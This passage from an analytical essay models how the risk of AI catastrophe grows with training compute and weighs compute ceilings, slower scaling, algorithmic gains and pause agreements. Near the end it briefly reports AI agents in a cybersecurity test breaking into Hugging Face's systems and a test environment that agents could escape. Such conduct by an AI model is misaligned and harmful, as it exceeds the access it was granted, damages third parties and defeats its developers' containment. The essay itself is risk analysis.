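If p is constant, every scale-up carries the same new risk. The danger may instead begin at a particular but unknown level of compute. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy often assume a threshold of this kind. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for instance, uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed to train such an AI, then combines this bound with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate the probability of its arrival for each year.

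For catastrophe, suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1e27 and 1e35 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and that crossing it leads to catastrophe half the time. Then

total risk = 50% × (tenfold steps from 1e27 to the ceiling ÷ 8)

A ceiling of 2e29 FLOP is 2.3 tenfold increases above 1e27, so the chance of crossing the dangerous level is 29% and the total risk is about 14%. A ceiling of 1e31 is four tenfold increases above 1e27 and gives a total risk of 25%. Without any ceiling, the total risk would be 50%.

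Each tenfold scale-up within the range adds the same 6.25 percentage points of cumulative risk, so the risk under an uncertain ceiling equals the risk at the average ceiling on a log scale. If the ceiling is equally likely to be 1e29 or 1e33 FLOP, the risk is 25%, the same as for a ceiling of 1e31. The risk from the next scale-up, if earlier ones have caused no catastrophe, still rises from 6.25% for the first scale-up above 1e27 to 11% for the eighth.

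The result depends heavily on the top of the range, which is the part we know least about. If the dangerous level must lie below 1e31 FLOP, a ceiling of 2e29 FLOP carries a risk of 29%. If the dangerous level could be as high as 1e41 FLOP, Davidson's estimate of the compute used by all of evolution, the same ceiling carries a risk of 8%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, used this kind of model to reconsider when AGI might arrive. In "It's this decade or bust", an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI* in *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he used to think it unreasonable to put so much of the probability of AGI in a single decade. He changed his mind because he came to think that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years, and that AI is passing through them unusually fast. He estimated more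 than ten this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips.

He attributes much of this speed to one-time gains, such as rising budgets and chips specialized for AI, and expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s.

On Nesov's projection, the largest training run grows from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2.2e29 in 2031, which adds 2.8 points of risk a year in the threshold model. If growth then slows to 1.4x a year, the added risk falls by two-thirds, to 0.9 points a year, but it continues for decades if the dangerous level of compute is high.

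Aschenbrenner's reasoning supports treating the next five years as more dangerous than any later five-year period. But it gives no reason to think that the dangerous level of compute can be reached this decade, because that depends entirely on the range a forecaster starts with.

### Whether slower scaling is safer

With a fixed p, the pace of scaling doesn't affect the total. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have studied when pace does matter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider two sources of danger, the level of technology and the speed at which it advances. Suppose the hazard per year is proportional to speed^ζ, where the exponent ζ measures how much speed contributes. The number of years spent at each level is proportional to 1 ÷ speed, so

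risk added at each level of technology ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

- If ζ is 0, only the level matters, and doubling the speed halves the risk, because people spend half as long at each dangerous level.
- If ζ is 1, speed has no effect. This is the model with a fixed p per scale-up.
- If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk.

When ζ is above zero and all the risk comes from new development, stopping completely is always safest, because the more dangerous levels never arrive. A true ceiling reduces this kind of risk whatever ζ is, because it stops scale-ups, while a slowdown helps only if ζ is greater than 1.

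Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth usually lowers total risk in the long run, or at least doesn't raise it. Besides shortening dangerous periods, growth makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

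In 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), Web Smith presents this as a strong case against slowing down. But according to a passage he quotes from the paper, faster growth increases the risk from new technology if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

The argument also applies to technology as a whole, not just AI training. A ceiling on training compute would still let vaccines, monitoring and most safety research advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result can reverse if safety improves over time regardless of the level of technology. In their example, the annual hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + years)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + years), humanity has a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it grows as (1 + years) to the power 1.5, that chance is zero.

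Safety research on AI could work in a similar way, since researchers need time to study one model before the next arrives. Suppose p is 10% when scale-ups come every 1.4 years, as they do when compute grows 5x a year, and halves for every two extra years between them. At five-year intervals there are 3.6 extra years, or 1.8 halvings, so p falls to 2.9%. The cumulative risk from three scale-ups is then about 8% instead of 27%. The next table shows results for different assumptions about how fast the extra time reduces the risk.

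| Extra years needed to halve p | p at five-year intervals | Total over three scale-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 8% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 22% |
| Extra time doesn't help | 10% | 27% |

These totals count only the extra time immediately before each scale-up. If what researchers learn before the first one also protects against the second and third, the 8% falls to about 4%. But later models may be more dangerous to begin with, which would raise all the totals.

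In November 2024, when news reports suggested that scaling was running into trouble, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI*. The group argued that slower progress would probably only delay superintelligence, from 2027 or 2028 to the mid-2030s. It wanted Congress to use the time to speed up safety research and require more reliable AI.

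The group gives no calculation for its dates. Its title may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how productive safety research is. Eight extra years would cut a 10% risk to 0.6% if the risk halves every two years, but only to 5.7% if it halves every ten years.

Nobody has measured that rate. The economist Li Gan makes it the central unknown in a model of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows AI from the point where it can automate software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts at nearly all mental work. The hazard at any moment is

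hazard = (danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Slowing down adds months of danger from the current model and leaves the total danger of advancing unchanged, so it lowers the overall risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, advancing at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, lowers that probability to 40%.

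The 75% and the 40% are both judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match them, so his model isn't evidence that a pause works so well. In the model, the group's judgments imply that ordinary safety research halves all later hazard about every eight months, three times as fast as the two-year halving in the first row of the table. Other estimates of the overall danger are much lower than 75%, such as the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers that Gan mentions.

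The risk depends on how developers use the time. Under one policy, a developer spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path. Hardware quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the developer's compute instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls to 8%, even with safety research about 30% less productive than in the main scenario. Customers get no service until the process ends at month 30.

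That policy relies on hardware growing quickly during the delay, which a physical ceiling would prevent. If compute grew only 1.4x in the year of waiting, development would still need 36% of the available compute. A shortage of chips also wouldn't make anyone spend more on safety. In Gan's model, a pause in which all compute serves customers halves the growth rate of safety knowledge. Extra time from a hardware slowdown is therefore probably worth less than the same amount of time from a deliberate pause with a safety program.

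### Sudden leaps from existing hardware

Using five-year steps assumes that the largest training run grows steadily, but it could jump, because a frontier run uses only a few percent of the world's AI chips. The share was 2.5% in 2025, so a run that used all the chips for the same length of time would be 40 times as large, or 1.6 tenfold increases, without any new hardware.

Such a run would be hard to carry out today because the chips belong to many companies, most of the chips are being used to serve customers, and the network links between sites are too slow for ordinary training methods. But a government could take over private data centers in an emergency, and researchers may find ways to train one model on widely scattered machines. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because many sites can generate attempts at problems and send back only the results. A company with a very profitable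 model would also have a reason to stop renting out its chips and use them to train a larger one.

A leap adds more risk than the same increase in smaller steps if safety depends on the time between steps, but not if p is fixed. In the example with five-year intervals and a two-year halving time, suppose the third scale-up follows the second immediately. Extending the rule to an interval of zero gives that step a p of 16%. The total for all three then rises from 8% to 21%, so a single leap undoes most of the benefit of going slowly.

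The possibility of such a leap is a good reason to count hardware as well as training runs. If installed capacity is growing faster than the largest run, the potential leap is growing too. A chip shortage limits both capacity and run size, while a rule that limits only run size lets unused hardware accumulate.

### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

A ceiling on hardware doesn't stop developers from getting more out of each operation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that physical training compute grows about 4.5x a year, while effective compute grows more than 10x, or more than 30x if improvements made after pretraining are included. At the 30x rate, hardware accounts for less than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

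If danger depends on what models can do, p should be the risk per tenfold increase in effective compute. Past increases in hardware have always come with better algorithms, so a risk estimated per tenfold increase in hardware has to be converted. If hardware grows 4.5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises 5.4-fold in that time, so effective compute grows 54-fold, or about 1.7 tenfold increases. A 10% risk per tenfold increase in hardware is then equivalent to a 5.9% risk per tenfold increase in effective compute.

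Now suppose hardware stops growing completely for ten years.

| Yearly efficiency gain with fixed hardware | Effective scale-ups in ten years | Risk over ten years | Risk in the threshold model, starting from 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | stays at 14% |
| 1.35x | 1.3 | 8% | rises from 14% to 22% |
| 3x | 4.8 | 25% | rises from 14% to 44% |

The last column treats the range from 1e27 to 1e35 as effective compute and starts from 2e29. If effective compute grew 3x a year, a decade under the ceiling would be about as dangerous as the 2.6 hardware scale-ups before it. The ceiling would still remove most of the risk if growth were 1.35x a year, the rate that work by Gundlach and colleagues implies for a developer who stays at a small scale.

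Continued efficiency gains are probably the strongest objection to relying on a hardware ceiling for safety. These gains would probably slow if training runs stopped growing, unless AI systems made up for it by doing more of the research. A forecaster who expects efficiency to keep tripling should treat a hardware ceiling as only a delay of a few years.

### Risk from systems that already exist

Even if the largest training run stopped growing, systems already in use would still pose state risks, and they can also do damage that nobody intended. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

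A small annual risk adds up. If existing systems carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk is 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century. When p is 10%, the 30-year risk equals the risk from about 1.4 further scale-ups. When p is 1%, it equals the risk from 15, which is more than remain before the most distant limit in the first table.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of risk from the level of technology, a permanent standstill makes catastrophe certain, because any constant hazard eventually produces one. They assume the hazard stays constant, but better defenses could reduce it without larger models. If the 0.5% annual hazard halved every ten years, the cumulative risk would be 6% over 30 years and would never exceed 7%.

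*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes another drawback of waiting. If superintelligent AI goes well, it might prevent most other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A ceiling that delays such AI leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

Whether a ceiling lowers total risk depends on p. Suppose it prevents two scale-ups that would have ended a background risk of 0.5% a year, so the background risk lasts another 30 years. At a p of 10%, the ceiling avoids a 19% risk but adds one of 14%, a modest improvement. At a p of 1%, it avoids only a 2% risk and still adds the 14%, so total risk rises.

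This comparison favors scaling as much as possible, because it assumes that two more scale-ups would reliably make the world safe. If larger models left the background risk unchanged or increased it, people would face the 14% with or without the ceiling, so the ceiling would not increase their risk. To justify hurrying, someone must therefore be confident that the next models will reduce other dangers, and must also estimate that the danger from training them is low.

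### Physical ceilings and chosen ones

Physical limits and shortages constrain every developer, and no one has to inspect for compliance. But they take effect at a level unrelated to safety, possibly after the most dangerous scale-ups. People can set a much lower ceiling and tie it to progress in safety, if they can enforce it.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), a forum post, was an early proposal to limit the growth of training runs. Nardo wanted to hold it to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050, which is 58% a year, or one tenfold increase every five years. Nardo modeled the target on the 2°C limit for global warming, a simple number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies.

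The limit starts at 1e24 FLOP in 2022 and rises to 6.3e24 in 2026 and 4e29 in 2050. Nardo chose a start date in the past so that nobody could gain a looser limit by delaying the negotiations. GPT-4 was already above the limit when OpenAI released it, and wouldn't have been allowed until March 2029. Grok 4 exceeded the limit by far more. It used about 80 times the limit for 2026, and a run of its size would have to wait until mid-2035.

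The limit would allow 2.9 scale-ups beyond Grok 4 by 2050, close to the number Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If 5.4 scale-ups would otherwise occur by 2050, and each carried a 10% risk, the limit would lower the total risk from 43% to 26%. The remaining scale-ups would also be five years apart, which would leave time for safety work.

A cap that started from Grok 4 instead would be easier for the leading companies to accept and would barely change the total. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would allow 5.0 scale-ups by 2050. After 2031, compute may grow by only 1.4x a year, which is slower than Nardo's limit of 1.58x, so the cap's main effect would come before then, by spreading out the scale-ups that would otherwise happen this decade.

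Nardo's full proposal is stricter than these figures suggest, because it also counts algorithmic progress. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, a run that uses it counts as three times as large. With efficiency tripling every year, raw training compute would have to shrink by 47% a year to keep effective compute within the limit. Counting algorithmic progress addresses the objection about better algorithms, but regulators would have to measure efficiency gains, and researchers' estimates of those gains differ more than tenfold.

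Several readers worried about unused hardware, and one argued that a cap should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, since otherwise someone could easily use the spare chips to build a model far ahead of everyone else's. Nardo's limit rises slightly faster than that, but AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster than Moore's law, because companies are buying more chips as well as better ones. If installed capacity grew 2.3x a year and training runs grew 1.58x, the leap someone could make by using the spare chips would grow more than sixfold in five years, or by 0.8 of a scale-up.

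The same problem affects an agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both stop advancing AI while their hardware keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly breaks the agreement could overtake the other, and the less time the other has to respond.

In Gan's example, a country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of hardware growth, it would need less than six months. Deterring it takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Joint safety research extends the 19 months to 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends them to 32. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement fails from the start.

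Those dates come from illustrative inputs, including compute that doubles every six months. A physical slowdown would make the leap that hardware growth allows after a pause much smaller. Over a two-year pause, hardware that grows 4x a year increases 16-fold, enough for a leap of 1.2 scale-ups. At 1.4x a year it roughly doubles, which is 0.3 of a scale-up. Countries might therefore find a long pause easier to keep in the 2030s than now, although most of the scale-ups expected this decade would already have happened by then.

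Companies have so far paused for much shorter periods. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and postponed its largest planned run until late August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

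At recent growth rates, a two-week pause delays about 0.025 of a scale-up, so it has almost no effect on N. It can still lower p if the company uses the time to fix a specific fault, such as a test environment that agents can escape from. The September pause had a condition for restarting, which makes it closer to a ceiling tied to safety. But each company set its own conditions and could change them, and none of the pauses applied to competitors.
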